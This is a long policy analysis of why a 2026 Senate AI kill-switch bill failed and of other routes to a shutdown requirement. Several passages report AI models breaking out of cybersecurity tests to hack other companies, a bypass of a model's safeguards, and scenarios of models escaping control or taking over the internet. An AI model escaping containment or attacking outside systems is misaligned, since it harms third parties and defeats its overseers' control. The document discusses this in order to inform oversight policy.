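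The House gives a rough idea of what happens without the veto. Volden and Wiseman found that 49 percent of the Senate bills that got past committee in 2017 and 2018 died in the Senate. The figure fell to 37 percent by 2021 and 2022, mainly because more of them became law inside larger bills. Only about 25 percent of House bills that got past committee died on the House floor. The veto probably explains some of the difference, but House leaders can also keep bills they don't want from getting that far. A lower death rate is also not necessarily better, since some bills should fail.

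Reformers have suggested putting time limits on holds or requiring more than one senator to place them. If objections on the floor also required two senators, and each of 99 senators independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, a request's chance of success would rise from 37 percent to 74 percent. If each senator had a 5 percent chance of objecting, it would rise only from 0.6 percent to about 4 percent. The rule would therefore mainly help bills that only one senator opposes.

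In practice it would probably save fewer than that, because a determined objector would look for a partner. Steven Smith, a political scientist who has studied the Senate for decades, warned the Senate Rules Committee that senators might change their tactics to get around a new rule on secret holds.

A time limit on objections seems better, because the best argument for the veto is that it prevents haste. An objection could stop a bill for, say, 30 days. Its supporters would then be entitled to two hours of debate and a vote that needed 60 senators. This would have given Paul time to find out what Kennedy's bill covered, and the vote would have shown how many senators supported it.

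Even that would not remove the shortage of floor time. If the Senate debated 200 blocked bills for two hours each, it would need 400 hours, or ten full working weeks, so someone would still have to decide which bills came first.

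## What does the failure show about the politics of AI regulation?

Kennedy's failure has at least three possible explanations. Most senators may have wanted a kill switch, but the procedure let a single senator block it. Too few senators may have wanted it. Or senators who wanted some kind of AI law may have held back because their leaders were negotiating a larger bill.

The objection does almost nothing to settle which is right. Suppose that either 9 or 60 of the other 99 senators opposed the bill, and that each opponent independently had a 50 percent chance of objecting. At least one objection would be practically certain with 60 opponents and 99.8 percent likely with 9. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should, after the objection, put the chance of 60 opponents at about 50.05 percent.

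The silence of the other 98 senators is no more informative, since they had no reason to take a position once Paul had objected. So the request doesn't show that the Senate opposes kill switches, or that a majority wanted one but was blocked by procedure. Nor does it show whether Paul's colleagues shared his reasons. What senators said and did elsewhere is better evidence of their views.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record shows |
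|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Many senators back a shutdown requirement and look for a way around the objection | Several Republicans called AI risks real; no sign of a push for a recorded vote |
| Preference | Leaders play down the danger, or senators who want rules want different ones | Both happened |
| Bargaining | Negotiators ask sponsors of smaller bills to wait, and return to those bills if talks fail | Talks were under way and stalled within two weeks; no report that anyone asked Kennedy to wait |

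### How worried were Republicans?

On 14 September, two days before Kennedy's request, President Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks had been making a similar case for some time. Sacks attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

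A Republican who voted for a shutdown requirement that week would have been voting for a guardrail that the president had just called unnecessary. Under unanimous consent, senators could avoid that vote and let the bill pass by staying silent. If many Republicans privately wanted the bill but feared Trump, they could have passed it this way with little political risk. Only Paul objected, which is consistent with such a group existing, but his objection meant that none of them had to reveal themselves.

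More than a dozen Republican lawmakers publicly disagreed with Trump, telling the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax." Kennedy talked about "The Terminator risk", meaning that AI systems might become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying the president was only rejecting predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years.

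It is unclear whether this was enough support for a law. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats when this Congress began. Even if every Democrat and independent had backed a shutdown requirement, which nobody has established, cloture would have needed 13 Republicans. Raw Story's article names four Republican senators who took the risks seriously or wanted Congress to regulate: Tillis, Kennedy, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Josh Hawley. John Thune, the majority leader, was a fifth. There were probably others, but a senator who takes a risk seriously can still dislike a particular bill.

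Thune, for example, told Axios a week after Kennedy's request, "I do think that the threats are real," but also complained of "fear mongering". Kight (2026) reports in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that Thune had spoken privately with Trump and thought him "not really dug in" against guardrails. Thune thought Trump preferred to let companies, rather than Congress or the administration, work out how to secure their systems. Kennedy's switch comes fairly close to that because companies would control it. But it would still be a federal mandate, and Thune gave no sign of wanting to spend floor time on it.

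Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found other Republicans who distrusted the big AI companies so much that they dismissed the warnings as a money grab. This distrust hurt the bill because the industry's own leaders were asking for regulation, and a senator who assumes they are lying will suspect a trick.

*Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, describes a "happy consensus" that same week among Republicans, whose leaders were calling AI fearmongering a political hoax. That is hard to reconcile with a dozen lawmakers saying otherwise on the record. It fits somewhat better with Kennedy's complaint that his caucus had "no appetite" for acting on AI, but Kennedy had just lost and had a reason to blame his colleagues. That morning, before the request, he had told Semafor he was unsure whether anyone would object.

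### Senators who wanted rules wanted different ones

Some of the senators who did not want the bill thought it did too much, while others wanted Congress to do something else, often something much stronger.

Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. A senator who thinks those measures are necessary might let Kennedy's bill through as harmless, or might worry that colleagues would pass it and consider the problem solved. In the House, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

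Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a more developed proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems, and companies could not deploy such a system without taking part. Evaluation happens before a model is released and a kill switch matters mostly afterwards, so a committee could have put both in one bill. But developers would find evaluation much more burdensome than a kill switch, because they would have to satisfy the government before they could earn anything from a model.

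Democrats generally favored stricter regulation than Republicans, but members of both parties were "all over the map", according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026), published on the morning of the request. Kennedy and Paul, both conservative Republicans from southern states, fit that description. The day before the request, Sanders had shared a Washington stage with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to call for curbs on AI, according to *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for* (Shalev, 2026).

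### Were senators waiting for a larger bill?

Throughout September, Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bipartisan AI safety bill. People close to the talks told Semafor on 10 September that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. The next day, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

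The negotiators had not published a text, so the terms come from people who had seen drafts or taken part in the talks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays reporting by Reuters, the draft would:

- give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks;
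- let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, with a right for the company to challenge the decision in federal court;
- override state AI laws.

The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

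Thune's account on 23 September made the bill sound milder. He described a version of a bill he and Klobuchar had introduced in earlier years. It would require companies to report serious risks and plan how to deal with them, but let them choose whether to have their models tested before release. He said Democrats wanted to make the testing mandatory, and that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules. Thune feared this would give the executive branch too much power.

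Testing mattered because, without the power to require it, officials deciding whether to block a model would have to rely largely on what the company chose to show them. The power to block unsafe models would therefore be weakest against the least cooperative companies. Requiring companies to prove their models are safe would help, but they could still choose which tests to run. Klobuchar said any deal must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which seems right. Thune's worry about executive power is also reasonable, but Congress could address much of it by writing the testing requirements into the law.

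By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said the negotiators lacked a bipartisan agreement, so the committee could consider the bill only in the lame duck session after the election, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The talks evidently resumed, because by about late October the three senators were close to a deal again. Disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which cites Punchbowl News. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of AI systems' risks, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or issue injunctions.

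These talks may help explain what happened to Kennedy's bill, because they give senators a motive for holding back. A negotiator who wants companies to accept a duty of care may not want colleagues to pass pieces of AI regulation separately. The leaders had also treated AI bills as parts of a package before. In July, Trump met Senate Republicans about an AI package that would include the Kids Online Safety Act, as Duball (2026) notes in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Cruz then called off a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

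But Paul was not one of the negotiators, and none of the reasons he gave concerned protecting their bill. The draft's reported terms also don't include a shutdown requirement. The power to block a release would apply before a model reached the public. Cruz described the work as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", whereas Kennedy was worried about a model escaping human control. The injunction power that Anthropic opposed might have let officials stop a model already in use, but this is unclear from the reports.

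Kennedy apparently did not expect a larger deal on AI and saw his own small bill as the only thing Congress could do soon. On the morning of his request, he told Semafor that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

Bargaining better explains why Mark Warner's request to pass his AI Safety Board bill failed. Cruz objected on 29 September, the day Semafor published his complaint about the stalled talks. As a negotiator, he had reason to block a Democratic bill that required access for outside examiners, because that requirement was close to the point in dispute. He might have objected anyway, since he has opposed such mandates for years.

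Procedure explains why the Senate didn't pass Kennedy's bill on 16 September, since the bill would have passed if Paul had been absent and nobody else had objected. But procedure doesn't explain well why no shutdown requirement has become law, because nobody has shown that 60 senators wanted one, and the House had already left until after the midterms. Disagreement about which rules to adopt explains the lack of a law better than indifference does. Bargaining probably kept some senators quiet, but there is little evidence for this.

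### Why did 99 senators agree in 2025?

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill, but 14 months later it still had not agreed on a federal AI safety law. The vote may not mean, then, that almost every senator wanted AI regulation.

The House had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. To satisfy the Senate's budget rules, senators reworded it so that states would have to accept the ban to get money from a $500 million infrastructure program, according to TIME's *Senators reject 10-year ban on state-level AI regulation*. Cantwell thought a loophole put states' access to $42 billion in broadband funding at risk, as The Texas Tribune reported in *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

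Marsha Blackburn, whose state is home to Nashville's music industry, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and allowed some state rules. After child-safety advocates criticized the compromise, she abandoned it and joined Cantwell in sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. Most Democrats already opposed the moratorium, so Republicans could keep it only if few of their own members defected, and they gave up once Blackburn switched sides. Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

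Cruz, the moratorium's champion, voted to remove it. He still wanted a moratorium and supported another attempt later that year. The 99 votes for removal therefore include senators who wanted the moratorium but saw that it had lost. A roll-call vote records more than an objection does, but it doesn't show how each senator would vote if their vote decided the outcome.

Even the real opponents of the moratorium agreed on little besides opposing it. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Blackburn sent Thune a letter in June 2025 asking him to drop the moratorium, and Paul and Hawley reportedly signed it too. By September 2026, Hawley wanted the federal government to evaluate advanced models. Blackburn was asking the Senate to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, and Paul objected to both that bill and Kennedy's kill switch. All three could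 sign the same letter because it opposed a measure rather than proposing one.

Suppose, for example, that 35 senators want strict federal rules, 35 want light federal rules that override state law, and 30 want to leave AI to the states. All 100 could vote against a moratorium that comes with no federal rules. But no plan is the first choice of more than 35 senators, so to reach 60 votes, any plan would need support from at least 25 who prefer a different one.

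Both outcomes also left the law as it was, even though the first can be read as a victory for regulation and the second as a defeat. States kept their AI laws in 2025 because the Senate rejected a change, and AI companies had no federal shutdown duty in 2026 because the Senate failed to create one.

Preemption makes a bargain even harder to reach. Many companies and their allies would accept federal rules mainly in exchange for relief from state ones, but safety advocates will give up state laws only for strong federal rules, which the companies resist. Some conservatives also dislike overriding states on principle, so adding preemption to a bill can lose votes as well as gain them. Cruz and the House Republican leader Steve Scalise pushed for preemption again in late 2025, without a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the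 AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes the alliance that helped defeat both attempts. Its members ranged from Bannon to Sanders, and it held together because it opposed a ban on state rules "without a strong federal alternative."

Cantwell said after the 99 to 1 vote that it gave the Senate time to create a national framework, IAPP reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Lawmakers introduced more safety bills, some within months, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). The vote set no deadline for agreeing on any of them.

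### The arguments behind the positions

A federal mandate applies everywhere at once, so a bad definition in one does more damage than a bad definition in a state law, and Congress rarely repairs its mistakes. This is a stronger libertarian argument than a general preference for innovation over rules. On this view, Paul was consistent in opposing federal intervention both times. In 2025 he opposed a federal ban on state rules, as Privacy Daily reported in *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025), and in 2026 he opposed a federal duty on companies.

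Other libertarians disagree with him about the states. Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* argues for a narrower kind of preemption. Under this approach, states could not stop companies from developing advanced models, but they could still police malicious uses such as deceptive political videos. The Senate has often drawn a similar line between people who misuse AI and companies that build it when passing bills by unanimous consent. The approach handles accidents badly, because a model can do what OpenAI's models did in July without anyone misusing it.

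**People worried about safety** can point to that break-in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote four days before Kennedy's request that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". If there is even a modest chance that he's right, waiting for the usual hearings is much riskier than requiring a switch that most companies could build cheaply. This is a good argument for acting soon, but a weaker one for passing Kennedy's bill that evening, because the House would not return until November and the Senate could have used the time to fix the definitions.

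Safety advocates also judge bills by whether someone can stop a dangerous model. When a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, some were "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make stopping a model harder, and the company promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Many advocates would probably have seen Kennedy's switch, which only a model's developer could use, as a useful first step at best.

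**AI companies** do not have a single position on regulation. In May 2025 Sam Altman told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. That is a fair complaint, but it supports having one national law rather than none. By June 2026 OpenAI had moved to what it called "reverse federalism", urging Congress to build on state measures, including a fairly strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supported, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In September an OpenAI executive asked Congress for "meaningful action over policy perfection". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, thought the risks were overblown.

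Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer is that they expect to survive it. A company that already has a safety team and a shutdown procedure loses little if the law requires them, and it gains if the law also restrains a careless rival or replaces several state laws. The company's warnings may still be sincere, but senators can judge whether a proposed rule would reduce the danger without settling that question.

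**Defenders of state authority** had the most success. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn says that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors spoke out against the moratorium. She argues that states can act quickly and that Congress can later adopt the best of their approaches nationwide. By her own account, she objected to removing state protections before Congress replaced them, but would accept preemption as part of a good federal law.

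This argument works better for some subjects than for others. A state can punish someone for making a deepfake of a neighbor without affecting people in other states, but running a frontier model differently in each state is harder. Cynthia Lummis told Raw Story that she is "normally a states' rights girl" but sees AI as interstate commerce, according to *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Kennedy's bill raised this problem less directly, since the reported descriptions mention a new federal duty but no limit on state laws.

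### Did money or public opinion decide it?

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on related fights. A group backed by Meta spent a seven-figure sum on ads supporting the 2025 moratorium, according to Obsolete. Leading the Future is an industry super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that it planned to spend many millions of dollars against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law.

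The moratorium failed anyway, so the advertising did not achieve what its sponsors wanted. Spending against one legislator might still discourage others from sponsoring safety bills, an effect that would be hard to detect because those bills would never be introduced. But there is no evidence that a company persuaded Paul to object, and he had opposed enough new mandates in other industries that he probably would have objected without persuasion.

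Direct access to the people drafting a bill probably matters more. In June 2026 Altman met Speaker Johnson, Chuck Schumer, Sanders and House Democrats working on AI. In September AI companies were commenting on the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft before the public could read it. If Punchbowl's sources are right, one company's objections were enough to delay a deal among three powerful senators. Advocacy groups were also commenting on the draft, but the reports do not credit any of them with that much influence.

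Cramer called Trump's dismissal of AI risks "the least popular position in America". This was a politician's guess seven weeks before an election, though he may well have been right. But a poll showing widespread fear of AI would not show support for Kennedy's bill, because people who fear AI may want a ban, distrust the companies that would control the switch, or never have heard of the proposal. A useful poll would describe what the bill requires, state who could use the switch and mention the harm to people who rely on the model. Even a large majority in such a poll would not have helped Kennedy on 16 September, because a single senator's objection is enough to block a unanimous-consent request.

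## How else could a shutdown requirement become law?

Rand Paul's objection blocked only the fastest route. A committee could still take up either kill-switch bill, or Congress could add a shutdown requirement to a larger bill, but on 8 December 2026 this Congress had less than four weeks left. States and the European Union make their own rules. The federal government already has some power too. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two models offline.

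### A committee vote

Either bill would normally go next to a markup, a meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee's chair chooses which bills get a markup, so the chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, four months after Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it. In a markup, the committee could fix the bill's exception for tests, which has mattered more since July. By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Both incidents, like OpenAI's, happened during cybersecurity tests. Lieu cited the hacks as a reason to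 pass his bill quickly, but a company's lawyers could argue that the bill as introduced would not have covered any of the three.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to use a different bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), to address models' escapes from tests. The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, deals with oversight of frontier models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup and for new language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Containment might have prevented the July break-in, whereas a kill switch could only have cut it short. There is no sign that the markup took place, and Trahan was still revising the bill in November.

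Kennedy's bill would probably go to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, was already negotiating a larger AI bill and could more easily add a kill-switch requirement to that than advance Kennedy's bill separately. There is no sign that Kennedy has repeated his request since September, or that any senator has introduced a Senate version of the House bill, H.R. 9917.

This route is slow even when nobody objects. The PIPELINE Safety Act took nearly seven months to get through the Senate, and a contested bill would also need days of floor time and 60 votes.

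### Two-thirds of the House

The House has its own fast track, called suspension of the rules. Members debate a bill for 40 minutes, can't offer amendments on the floor, and pass it if two-thirds of those voting agree, which is 290 if all 435 members vote. The Speaker controls which bills are considered this way. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act under suspension in April 2025, by 409 votes to 2.

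A kill switch requirement might also get two-thirds of the vote. H.R. 9917 has a sponsor from each party, and the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The institute favors regulation, and people tend to endorse a safety measure when nobody mentions its possible drawbacks. The poll is decent evidence that members could safely vote yes, but not that voters would punish them for voting no.

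Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the bill "in a lame duck session". But Republicans control the House schedule until January, and Speaker Mike Johnson has defended President Trump's dismissal of AI fears.

Suspension would also get the bill through only one chamber. To finish before January, the Senate would almost certainly have to pass it by unanimous consent, and Paul could object again. He would probably like this bill even less than Kennedy's, because it lets a federal department order the shutdown.

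### Starting again in January

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of bills that expire with the old one can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go back to a committee. The kill-switch bills would lose little by starting over, since neither seems to have made any progress in committee. Kennedy and Paul both have Senate terms that run until January 2029, so they could repeat their exchange in the new Congress.

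The House will change more, because Democrats will have the majority. On 18 November they elected Lieu caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. His bill would no longer need a two-thirds vote, because Democrats will control the schedule and can bring it up under the ordinary rules, which require only a simple majority.

At a conference on 1 December, Lieu told the AI industry, "You're gonna get regulated." He also planned to release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). A bill released that late has almost no chance in this Congress, so it is best read as a draft for the next one.

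Even if a Democratic House passed the bill, it would face the same obstacles in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### The annual defense bill

The defense authorization act is the best-known must-pass bill. Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades, and members often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. A senator who dislikes one section has to decide whether to vote against the whole bill.

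By October, the full House had passed its version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In most years, the leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiate a final text, and each chamber votes on it as a whole.

A sponsor can try to add a provision to the defense bill at several points, and the committee stage is usually the easiest. In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added language to keep humans in charge of decisions to use lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). His amendment concerned military AI, which the committee already handles. A shutdown requirement for commercial chatbots would be harder to add,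 because other committees claim that subject and negotiators usually want approval first from those committees' chairs, including Cruz.

Adding a provision on the Senate floor can run into the same problem Kennedy had, since senators often need unanimous consent to get a vote on an amendment or to include it in a package. Negotiators can avoid this by putting the provision into the final text. Paul could still oppose the bill, but he would need 40 other senators to block it with him.

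Members of Congress have recently tried to attach other AI measures to the defense bill. In September 2026 senators sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). This could matter for safety, because without an exemption, competitors that agree to slow down together may risk breaking competition law. In December 2025 lawmakers kept preemption of state AI laws out of the previous defense bill despite pressure from the White House, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported. If the president couldn't get a contested AI provision into a must-pass bill, Kennedy or Lieu would probably find it at least as hard.

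The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the 2027 defense bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Negotiators were willing to include matters unrelated to defense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one division on water projects, another on forests and a last one called "Other Matters". It is unclear from early coverage whether the bill contains any AI shutdown language. If it doesn't, the next defense bill would be the obvious place to add it. Committees normally begin work on that bill in the spring or summer, and Congress usually finishes in December, so a shutdown requirement added in 2027 might become law about a year from now.

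A year-end spending bill could include a shutdown requirement sooner, but party leaders control those bills tightly, and there is no sign that they want to add one.

### State law

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training any model that exceeded a set amount of computation and used computing power costing more than $100 million. It would also have required companies running large computing clusters to have a way to cut off customers' models.

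SB 1047 was stronger than either federal bill in that it applied to models in training and did not depend on a sale, so it would have covered a powerful model that a company used only in-house. It avoided the problem of downloadable models by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size and ignored how people used them. A small model making medical decisions could be exempt while a large one answering simple questions was covered. This is a good criticism of a general AI safety law, but it is less convincing for a shutdown requirement, because the models most likely to escape human control are probably the most capable ones, which have usually been the most expensive to train.

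California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within one day if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.

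Neither law requires a kill switch, and no other state appears to require frontier developers to have one. A company could obey both laws without being able to shut down its model, though its published plan would look rather weak.

A state could pass a shutdown requirement faster than Congress. California's legislature took less than seven months to pass SB 1047, it has no filibuster, and the governor who vetoed the bill leaves office in January 2027. Most of the leading US developers are based in California, so a state law would apply to them directly. It would be less effective against a company that neither operated nor sold there.

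Congress could still override such a law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown, so California might be able to pass SB 1047 again, but companies would probably argue that the ban covered it. A revised version would let states keep more protective laws, according to Trahan's November summary, and Lieu also wants federal rules that states can strengthen. Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so a state might have to spend the first year of a new shutdown requirement defending it.

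### The European Union's stop button

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a stop function in systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Companies must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then halt in a safe state, which matters if it controls a gas supply, for example.

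Paul's question about doctors has a fairly clear answer in Europe. The Act, as adopted, treats AI medical software as high-risk if it needs an outside safety assessment, and software that helps doctors choose a treatment often needs one. Some drug-prescription tools would therefore need a stop function. But a hospital would only need to be able to halt its own tool, which is much less than Paul seemed to have in mind.

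The same feature makes the European rule a poor substitute for Kennedy's bill. When an employer stops its hiring software, the model behind it keeps running for everyone else. If that model were attacking other companies from its developer's servers, the employer's stop button would not end the attack.

Companies may also not have to provide the stop function for some time. The rule was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

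For frontier models, the more relevant part of the Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers were due to begin in August 2026. A recall would remove a model from the European market, but the developer could keep it running in the United States.

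### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a US government order. The order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

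The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes, so most of what the public knows about its contents comes from Anthropic. The company said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case for the order. The firm describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

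Export law restricts what foreigners may receive, and it can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order, as Anthropic described it, did not tell the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic cut off everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. Its other models stayed available.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The order had covered the two models for 18 days.

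The episode shows that a company can turn off a hosted frontier model for all its customers on short notice, and that the executive branch can make this happen with a letter to one company, without waiting for Congress. But the power is badly suited to an AI emergency. A developer that checked its users' nationality could keep serving a dangerous model to Americans. And if a model escaped its developer's control inside the United States, the main problem would have nothing to do with foreign customers.

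An export order also doesn't require a company to build a kill switch in advance. It can require a company to stop providing access, but it works only if the company is able to. It also gives the company less protection than H.R. 9917 would. The 2018 law behind most US export controls exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, whereas H.R. 9917 would let a company appeal to a federal court.

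Lieu's office made the June order part of its case, saying that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. The export law was indeed an awkward tool for this. The office also says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June order and the July break-in, but the bill's current wording makes that doubtful. A weakness in a model's safeguards is a covered incident only if it leads to something on the bill's list, so DHS might not have been able to act in June. In July, the exception for tests might have applied. To replace improvised export orders, the bill would need to let DHS act on a serious risk before anything has gone wrong, which would make opponents of federal control like it even less.

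### What companies have promised

Companies could also keep a kill switch without any law. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to set limits on the severe risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Each company would lose money by stopping. The promise doesn't require anyone to build or test a way of shutting down a model already in use, though some news reports called it a kill switch.

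The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government assess their models' hacking abilities and to give it access up to 30 days before release. In early August the White House met the companies to discuss how the reviews would work. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Such a review might catch a dangerous ability early, but the developer would still decide what to do next.

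A company can usually drop a voluntary promise without being fined, but California's SB 53 is a partial exception. A large developer that fails to follow its own published safety plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the plan says the company will keep and test a kill switch, the state can enforce that promise. The company can rewrite the plan, but it must publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A million dollars is trivial for a company this large, so the embarrassment of explaining the change might deter it more than the penalty would.

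Even without a new law, a developer that already has a working kill switch could write it into its California plan, along with how often it tests the switch and who may use it. Companies that say they want regulation would give up very little by doing this.

### Comparing the routes

The table leaves out one obstacle that applies to every federal bill, which is that the president can veto it.

| Route | How long it could take | Who could block it | How strong the duty could be |
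|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent in the Senate, then the House | Days | Any one senator; House leaders | As strong as the bill |
| Committee and ordinary votes | Months or years | Committee chairs; leaders of either chamber; 41 senators | As strong as the bill |
| House suspension, then the Senate | Days in the House | The Speaker; 146 members if all vote; then any one senator, or 41 if leaders give it floor time | As strong as the bill |
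| Next defense bill | About a year | A few negotiators and committee chairs; 41 senators | Strong, if negotiators don't water it down |
| California law | Under a year to pass, if lawmakers move as fast as in 2024 | Legislative leaders; a majority in either chamber; the governor; Congress or the courts later | Strong for developers in the state, including for in-house models |
| EU AI Act | Already law, though high-risk rules may start late | No single country | Stop function for high-risk systems; recall of frontier models within the EU |
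| Export order | Days | The administration itself | Can cut off access; no duty to build a switch |
| Company promise | Immediately | The company | Weak, though California can enforce a published plan |

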